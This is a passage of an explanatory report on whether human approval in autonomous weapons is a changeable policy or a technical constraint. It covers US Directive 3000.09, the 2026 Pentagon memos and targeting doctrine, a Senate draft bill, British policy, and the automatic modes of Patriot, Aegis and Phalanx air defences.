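# Human approval in autonomous weapons as a changeable policy or a technical constraint

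## What it means for a weapon to require human approval

Human approval means that a person authorises an attack before a weapon carries it out. Armed forces that field drones, guided missiles and targeting software commonly state that a person always takes this decision. The approval step is the point in an attack at which the person must act. It is a policy configuration if it exists only because a rule or a software setting requires it, and the weapon's user can remove it without rebuilding anything. It is a technical constraint if the hardware, the software or the custody of a key prevents the weapon from firing unless a person acts. In either case, an official can truthfully say that a human approves every strike.

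A manufacturer could sell a small attack drone in two versions with the same airframe, camera and onboard computer. In the designation version, an operator watches the video, marks one vehicle on the screen and orders the attack. Software then steers the drone through the last part of its flight, which is called terminal guidance. In the search version, the operator draws an area on a map, enters a type of target, such as a tank, and launches the drone. The software looks for a match and attacks when it finds one. A soldier watching from the ground could not tell the two versions apart. They may share much of their code, since following a marked tank and finding an unmarked one both require software that can distinguish a tank from its background.

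### Where a person can act during an attack

Military doctrine breaks an attack into steps. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) sets out the sequence that NATO forces follow for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. The drone's attack can be described more simply. The camera finds an object. The operator or the software identifies it as an enemy tank and tracks it as it moves. The next step is selection, the choice of this tank as the one to attack. The drone then engages the tank, meaning it uses force against it, and afterwards someone assesses the damage.

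Human approval can come at several points. A commander can approve the area, the type of target and the time window before launch. An operator can confirm the identification, pick one tank out of several, or give the final order to fire. In the designation version, the operator selects the target and then orders the engagement. In the search version, the last human act that the weapon requires comes before it has found anything, so the person who launches it does not know which tank it will hit, when, or exactly where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this ignorance as a core problem with autonomous weapons.

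Selection also happens in stages. For planned attacks, Sari describes a series of filters. Political leaders decide which types of target the staff may consider, analysts list candidates and check the intelligence behind them, reviewers assess whether each one is a lawful military objective, and commanders rank and approve those that remain. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that the target in front of them is the one on the list. Armed forces could in principle automate any of these tasks, and they have already automated parts of many. So "a human selected the target" might refer to a reviewer's decision last week, a gunner's decision two seconds ago, or someone merely confirming what software had picked out. Sari notes that automation can reduce the operator's role to such confirmation.

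Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets without firing is a decision-support system, and a person must make at least one decision between its output and any use of force. A search weapon requires no human decision after launch. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area until a target appears, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without further confirmation. An anti-radiation missile fired at one particular radar also homes on radar signals, but a person has already chosen the radar. Sari points out that if a crew widens a homing missile's release settings so that its seeker may select any target of a given class within a search area, the missile begins to do what the Harpy does.

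### The loop and the three US categories

Writers on autonomous weapons often describe a person's role by its place in a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches the weapon and can stop it. A human out of the loop takes no part after activation. The first two arrangements differ mainly in what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator is overloaded or jamming has cut the radio link, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop does.

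The US Department of Defense defines three categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the meaning is the same because the directive defines an operator as a person. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

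Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. By these definitions, the designation drone is semi-autonomous and the search drone is autonomous. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The boundary is less clear in use. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as attacking the group that a person selected.

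The word "intended" ties the semi-autonomous category to how the department plans to use a weapon, which may be capable of more. The directive counts some missiles that pick up their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. With these missiles, the human choice depends on where and when the crew fires. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate with full autonomy but serve as semi-autonomous ones "by doctrine and policy alone", and gives the Altius drones of the US company Anduril as a likely example.

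The loop terms are even less precise. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the targeting doctrine that US forces revised in April 2026 describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and foresees others in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. This is a move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". A department official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that statement doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

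### Four questions about an approval step

None of these labels shows how firmly an approval step is fixed. A better way to judge this is to ask what must change for the weapon to fire without approval, who can change it, how long the change takes, and who would notice.

If the designation drone already contains the search software and only a standing order forbids crews to use it, approval rests on a written rule. If the manufacturer offers both functions in a menu, approval is a selectable mode. If the manufacturer left the search function out, someone has to rewrite the software before the drone can search for targets on its own. Approval could also depend on an interlock, a device that blocks one action until another has taken place, such as a firing circuit that closes only on a signal from the operator's console. A missing component has a similar effect, as in a drone with no computer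 able to recognise anything. Finally, the warhead might arm only with a code held by someone else, such as a higher headquarters or a foreign supplier.

The answers below are rough estimates for a small drone, not measurements.

| What holds approval in place | What must change | Who can change it | How long it takes | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule | An order or a document | The authority that issued it; a crew can also ignore it | Minutes for an order, months for a formal revision | Those who receive the order; the weapon looks the same |
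| A selectable mode | A setting | The operator, or a supervisor with a password | Seconds | Anyone who reads the weapon's log, if it keeps one |
| Software that needs rewriting | Code, followed by testing and loading | The developer, or a user with access to the code | Days to months | The programmers and testers; outsiders only if they examine the code |
| A missing or blocking component | A part or a circuit | A workshop or the manufacturer | Hours for one drone, far longer for a fleet | Mechanics, parts suppliers, anyone who opens the casing |
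| A key that someone else holds | The keyholder's consent, or the lock itself | The keyholder, or an owner able to defeat the lock | Moments with consent; without it, as long as the lock resists | The keyholder, unless the owner bypasses the lock in secret |

The first two rows are policy configurations and the other three are technical constraints. The technical constraints are usually harder to remove, but not always, since a law that a legislature must repeal can last longer than a part that a mechanic can pull out with pliers.

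For the search drone, the answer to the first question is that nothing needs to change, because it can already attack a tank that no person has approved. The remaining questions don't apply, since there is no barrier to measure. The drone needs a person only to launch it. An army could add a rule that crews must watch the video and break off the attack unless an officer confirms the target. That rule would be an approval step of the kind in the first row. The officer who gave the order could withdraw it over the radio in a minute, and an inspector who took the drone apart would find no trace of the change.

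The designation drone could belong in any row of the table. If the approval requirement is a menu setting, the crew can change it in seconds, and perhaps only a log records the change. If it is a hardware interlock, a technician has to open and rewire each drone, and a unit that did this to hundreds of them would need workshop time, parts and people who might disclose the work. If the drone simply lacks search software, writing it from scratch means collecting images, training a recognition program and testing it, which could take months. But this manufacturer has already written that software for the other version, which has an identical computer. A buyer who owns both versions may only have to copy the file across, if the drones accept it. The strength of a software barrier therefore depends on what other software exists for the same machine and who has it.

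The fourth question is hard for outsiders to answer. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people took part in individual attacks. Even the institution that wrote a rule can miss departures from it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a US Government Accountability Office audit that surveyed officials from ten military AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the memo's tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The memo covers much more than the approval of attacks, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but it took an audit to reveal these problems.

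### What an owner can undo

None of the barriers in the table is permanent. A state that owns a weapon has physical access to it, can hire engineers and can take its time, so it can replace a circuit, write new code or swap a lock for its own. The US Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms in its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but they are meant to stop unauthorised parties, not the department itself. Before it fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the department also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety requirement, but it also means that a software barrier in such a weapon may not take long to remove.

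A policy configuration and a technical constraint therefore differ in the cost, time and visibility of removing the approval step. The difference can be large. An army that only needs to change a setting can remove the step the same day the fighting turns against it. If the army instead needs six months to refit its drones, it will fight with the approval step in place during that time, and suppliers, allies or legislators may learn of the refit before it is finished.

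### When a person approves and decides nothing

An approval step can be impossible to remove and still achieve very little. The interlock in the designation drone guarantees only that the console sent a signal, not that the operator looked at the picture, had time to doubt it or had any information that the software lacked. Someone could tape the button down, but more often, probably, the operator presses it because the software has drawn a box around a vehicle and the last forty boxes were right. Psychologists call this habit automation bias.

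The best-known term for what is missing is "meaningful human control". It entered the debate through Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that, to be meaningful, control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

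People soon began using the phrase without the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, warned that one speaker might then mean control over a weapon system, another control over its critical functions and a third control over each attack. Governments also use their own phrases. The US uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its policy, and Britain adopted "context-appropriate human involvement". In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, campaigners criticised the British position for its lack of detail.

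Much of the disagreement over these phrases is about when a person must make the judgment. A British minister told the House of Commons in June 2013 that weapons would always be under human control, and added that a person sets the parameters when defensive systems run in automatic mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). On that view, careful decisions before launch are a form of control. Boulanin and colleagues list three kinds of control: limits on the weapon's targets, area and running time; measures that keep civilians out of the area where it operates; and supervision by a person who can intervene. The first two can be put in place before launch. A commander who sends the search drone for twenty minutes over desert that holds only an armoured column may know more about what it will hit than an operator who has three seconds to accept a blurred shape in a town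 as a target.

The objection is that the desert can change after launch, and that the commander approved a category of target without seeing the tank itself. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when they activate a search weapon. Either a person or the machine has to finish the check after launch. By Sari's account, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the operator must complete the check before launch and that no one may delegate legal assessments to a machine.

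States have not settled the matter. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons under that treaty for more than a decade. In November 2026 they gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The definition in the draft before their expert group in June excludes any system for which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The designation drone would fall outside that definition whenever its operator marked the tank, even if the operator could turn on the search function by selecting one menu item.

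## Written rules on human judgment and how they are changed

The main American rule on human approval is Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons with autonomous functions from their design to their use in combat. Its central requirement is that such weapons be "designed to allow" the people in charge of them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this requirement even if no one approves its individual attacks. A few officials can change the requirement.

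### What the wording demands

"Designed to allow" requires the weapon to give people an opportunity to use their judgment. A drone with an approval screen arguably meets this requirement even when the crew has turned the screen off. The judgment can come from a commander as well as an operator, so an officer who chose the area and the type of target beforehand may have supplied all of it. "The use of force" is broad enough to mean a whole mission. The US Department of Defense defined "operator", "failure" and "target selection" in the directive's glossary but not "appropriate", a gap that Xiaodon Liang also points out in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

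The directive is more exact about time and place. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from the operator. Suppose a commander limits the search drone, which looks for tanks on its own, to twenty minutes over one valley. During that time it may attack any tank it finds there, and no one has to look at the tank first. After that it must stop or get new instructions.

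People who authorise or operate these weapons must also act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. Those orders can require approval for every attack, but the requirement lasts only as long as the orders do, and the next operation may have different ones.

One design requirement probably makes human approval easier to remove. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions. Crews need to be able to turn off a faulty function, but the requirement also means that the department expects operators to be able to turn autonomous functions on and off.

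### The senior review

The directive's strongest safeguard is a review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

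In the first round, the reviewers check that the design lets people exercise judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and limits the consequences of failures. In the second, they look for proof, such as realistic tests, adequate training, understandable controls and a completed legal review. The directive doesn't ban any class of autonomous weapon, and the search drone could pass both rounds.

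Four kinds of weapon skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work as autonomous ones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
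- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because a ship's crew facing dozens of incoming missiles can't approve each interception, and the missiles carry no civilians. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is less clear-cut because it depends on what the department intends. The designation drone, whose operator marks each target, needs the full review if it also has a search function that the department plans to use, since the directive explicitly covers weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. If the software is installed but the department has no plan to use it, the drone arguably needs no review.

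Other provisions are meant to catch later changes to a weapon or how it is used. Program officials must document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and once before fielding. Combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in a region or a field of warfare, must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without senior approval. Engineers must test any new operating state that a software change creates. An officer who turned on the drone's search function for one strike would break several of these rules, but nothing in the drone would prevent it.

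Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or put a time limit on the waiver. The waiver covers only the review, so the requirement to design for human judgment would still apply, but the usual officials would not have checked that the weapon meets it.

Outsiders have little way of knowing how often weapons pass the review, receive a waiver or need neither, because the public record would look the same in each case. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a trade news site, that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

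### Who can rewrite the directive

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review and can also replace the directive. Ashton Carter signed the original, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as deputy secretary, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in the same post in January 2023. Neither needed a vote in Congress. The secretary and the president can also order a rewrite, as the president did in 2026.

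The 2023 revision left the directive's central standard unchanged but expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs review and a working group to advise weapons programs. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the policy, described the aim as clearer language, so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would read the directive the same way. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal. Both accounts can be true, because a program manager who knows exactly which approvals to seek is more likely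 both to seek them and to build the weapon.

A rule can also weaken without any change to its text if the offices that help carry it out lack staff or funding. The directive requires weapons that use AI to comply with the department's principles for responsible AI, and a small division helps teach staff how to apply them. KJZZ reports that the division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and that government auditors thought the department unlikely to fill the rest. The directive gives a larger role to the office that oversees operational testing, which sets standards for realistic trials and judges whether weapons meet them. The department's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

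### The assurance that a human is always in the loop

In June 2026 a defense official told the news site NOTUS that, according to Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". Much of it covers weapons that need no further human action once activated, and its senior review exists so that the department can build and field them.

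The official added that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This matches the directive, but responsibility is different from approval, since a commander is responsible for a minefield without approving any of the individual explosions.

Another official was more specific that month, telling Bloomberg in a report carried by NDTV that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This may well be accurate for current offensive weapons. Just Security knew of no report that US forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it also found no direct official denial. The statement is harder to reconcile with the exempt defensive weapons, which by definition select and engage targets under supervision, unless the official did not count older automatic defences as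 AI. The official was describing current practice, which the department could change without breaking the directive, as long as the weapon had passed the directive's review.

### The January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for his department (Department of War, 2026). The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

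Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that this memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The published text doesn't support that. Hegseth mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment over the use of force in the memo's six pages, and omitting a directive from a memo does not cancel it. Officials continued to cite the directive for months afterwards. The memo has a classified annex that could contain more, but Human Rights Watch did not claim to rely on it.

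Still, the memo put indirect pressure on the directive. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the department's chief AI office to bring all existing guidance on AI into line with the memo. He also required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", a demand behind the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

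The order that matters most for human approval may be the one creating a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The senior review is such a requirement, but it is unclear whether the board may waive it, because the directive reserves that decision for the deputy secretary. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and so has to both scrutinise these weapons and remove obstacles to them. The Arms Control Association took the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, which fits the text better than the claim that one of them had already been removed.

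### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April the military approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes AI that initiates actions while a human monitors. It also states that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

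That chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon or cancel the senior review. Elsewhere, the document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war, and states in an appendix that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply any. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, so Hegseth's January memo may have influenced them less than the timing suggests.

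The doctrine is unclassified, but the department did not release it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. People outside the government learned of the change about two months later, when Bloomberg reported on a copy it had obtained. The same day, the department announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and its chief AI officer promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". A system in which AI initiates an attack while a person watches might fit that description, but it would not have a human in the loop in the ordinary sense of the term.

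### The order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on June 5, gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews of it after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

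The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment". Its closest requirement is that AI systems be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The president did insist on accountability at every level of command, so an updated directive could keep the old standard and still comply, but it could also replace that standard with supervision.

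Another clause of the memorandum requires the government to make sure that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend. A supplier that held the only key to a weapon's AI would have that capability. The memorandum therefore rules out at least one technical constraint that an outsider could impose on the department, but it leaves open how firmly the department binds itself.

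Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the deadline within a week. In a letter, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. He argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the department's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Gallego requested answers by June 26.

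Others saw the rewrite as a chance to extend the directive. It applies only to weapon systems, a term the department usually reads as the drone or missile that delivers the force. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs weapons. If software in a network picks a truck and sends a simple drone to hit it, the drone looks semi-autonomous because it goes where the network sends it, but no person has chosen the truck. Under Bondar and Mande's definition, the network would be an autonomous weapon. In the same paper, they urge the United States to experiment with autonomy faster because Russia already does.

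The 90 days ended on September 3. Three months later, no updated directive had appeared in public and no news report had described one. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update and kept it internal, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive is the latest version that people outside the government can read, and they cannot be sure it still applies.

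### A command for autonomous warfare

Meanwhile, the department began building an organisation to field these weapons quickly. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued in the speech that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The next day, the acting Army secretary ordered the service to speed up work on autonomous weapons and combat vehicles so that units receive them by fiscal year 2028.

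Under an internal memo of November 30, the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Sources disagree about how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress, although the Senate must confirm the commander and special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Under the memo, if no legislation comes, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

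The command would not remove the approval step from any weapon. As a combatant command, it would fall under Directive 3000.09, and its commander would have the same duty as other commanders to stay within approved uses. However, the directive assigns the duty to submit weapons for senior review to the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command. A new command with its own purchasing powers would not be on that list unless it were added.

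### What the Senate draft would put into law

Congress could set the standard by law instead of leaving it to the department. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act, the annual bill that sets military policy, on June 10. The committee's Republican majority accepted text on autonomous weapons that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee still supports autonomy and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

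The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as NOTUS points out, does not explain what such judgment would look like. Its more concrete requirements concern what the weapon must be able to do. By the Arms Control Association's account, a system would have to

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or terminate;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
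- give its controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

These parts would turn policy into a design requirement. A crew can terminate an attack only if engineers have built the drone with a receiver and software that responds to the crew's signal. Records need storage, and if the drone destroys itself, they also need a transmitter or a copy at the ground station. An inspector could check for these features but could hardly check for "appropriate levels" of human judgment.

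The draft's requirements would not make any weapon wait for approval. A search drone with a working abort button, a video feed and a good log might comply while attacking tanks that nobody had confirmed. The draft would build in a human on the loop, but an army could meet even the requirement for manual control with a menu setting. Whether a drone complies when jamming cuts its radio link would depend on how strictly the department reads "supervise". A drone that keeps hunting after it loses contact would fail if the word means supervision throughout the flight, but would pass if it means that supervision is possible under normal conditions.

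The draft would also write the existing senior review into law. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the review, because it can waive only requirements that do not come from statute, and a new edition of the directive could not abolish it. Whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review in an emergency would depend on the final wording. The draft would also add a repository of failures and near misses, and a flat ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The nuclear ban is much firmer than any of the draft's rules on conventional weapons.

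None of this was law in early December 2026. The Senate and the House must agree on one text, and it was still undecided whether that text would include the provisions on human judgment. The only recent news on a related part of the bill concerns a separate Senate section that would create a command for robotic systems. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had signalled trouble for the new command. That is weak evidence about the weapons provisions, which could stay in the bill even if the command is dropped.

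### Why officials prefer flexible wording

The vagueness of "appropriate" is deliberate. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. Requiring a person to approve each shot would suit a drone over a town, but it could keep a ship from responding in time to a missile attack. A rule loose enough to protect the ship would allow the drone too much autonomy. On this view, a single standard for every weapon has to leave the level open, and reviewers then decide it case by case.

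The other reason is that the technology changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be outdated six months after someone writes it. Horowitz, who has since left government, said the drafters made the 2023 version adaptable for this reason. He was not very worried about the new update because the military wants weapons that work reliably. He is partly right, since an unpredictable weapon endangers the troops who launch it, which gives commanders their own motive for testing and control. But that motive only protects against malfunctions and does nothing to keep a person in the decision once the weapon works well.

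Critics argue that the department can hardly fail to meet an undefined standard. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. Senator Gallego, who worries about where flexibility leads, told NOTUS that once people leave the decision, it becomes easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. The case-by-case defence also depends on reviewers being independent and actually holding reviews, and the department discloses neither the cases nor the results.

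The two sides' positions are partly compatible. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. That would set a fixed minimum in law and leave policy above it flexible. The law could explicitly exempt the ship's defences, as the directive already does. The harder disagreement is over what the minimum should require. The law would allow the search drone if a commander's decision to launch counts as the human decision, but not if a person must choose each target.

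### Britain's version

British policy is worded differently but is as flexible as the American policy. The Ministry of Defence's rulebook on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional study. A companion document uses the campaigners' phrase, meaningful human control, but says this is achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Both oversight and involvement could describe a person who only watches. NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", are no more specific.

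Thin evidence from 2026 suggests that Britain may loosen its practice. A Russian news item, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, mentions in one line that the Financial Times learned Britain may let AI choose targets in war. That could mean software that proposes targets for an officer to confirm, which British policy already seems to permit, or weapons that pick targets after launch. Using such weapons would be a large change in practice, though the ministry might not have to change its written policy to allow it.

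## Weapons in which approval is an operating mode

Several air defences let their users choose whether a person must approve each shot. The Patriot missile battery, the Aegis ship system and the Phalanx gun can all select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that they have had such functions for decades. A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), counted at least 89 countries that had automatic air defences.

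### The modes of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a computer classifies whatever the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the battery doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Hawley was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and had more than 35 years of experience with Army air defences. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticises the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence what the software does.

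Aegis connects the radars, computers and missiles of a US Navy warship. Its crews can automate separate parts of the work by activating "doctrines", which are rules in the ship's computer. One rule might label a track hostile if it approaches from a certain direction above a certain speed and gives no friendly reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. Another rule can make the ship fire at any track that meets set conditions.

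*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the settings of the two systems match closely.

| What the person does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| Judges what each track is | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Lets the software label tracks | Automatic identification mode | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines |
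| Fires at threats that the software has picked out | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| Watches, and can halt an engagement | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The approval step disappears between the third row and the fourth. The radar, the missiles and the crew stay the same.

Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship on its current path, and whether its speed is within preset limits, which the crew can adjust. It doesn't need to identify the object, and guns of this type seldom have IFF equipment. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that an operator normally controls the gun directly and turns on the automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track and engage,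 but SIPRI assumed that such guns normally run automatically under supervision.

### Who changes the mode, and why

The main argument for automatic fire is that there is little time to respond. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers two kilometres in less than seven seconds, and several may arrive together. Britain's Rapier air-defence system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Tanks have even less time. Some carry active protection systems, which shoot down incoming rockets and missiles at very short range. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. SIPRI found 17 models of these systems and reported that all were designed to work without a human authorising each shot; the crew can only switch the system off.

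According to SIPRI, a commander decides whether to activate an air-defence system and can stop it at any time. This is a matter of policy, as are the arrangements below that level, which vary. SIPRI found too little public information to compare them in detail. On Phalanx, the operator switches between modes. SIPRI reports that the fully automatic mode on Aegis is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. For Patriot, Army guidance set a default mode for the whole force.

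Phalanx is exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09, but Horowitz argues that a person still exercises judgment when it fires by itself, because a commander has authorised its use and an operator has chosen the automatic mode. His argument works well for a ship at sea under missile attack, where almost nothing harmless flies straight at it at missile speed. The operator doesn't know which missile the gun will hit first, but has little need to. Using the automatic mode is much riskier when many friendly aircraft are nearby.

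The need for speed also doesn't explain why some weapons offer this choice. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and attack one without further human input, or it can follow a laser that someone points at a particular target. An attacker usually has more than seven seconds to decide whether to strike a tank column. The argument for letting the missile search is that it can find a target when nobody is in a position to mark one.

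### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and the computer is much more likely to misidentify objects. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software could not handle ambiguous cases.

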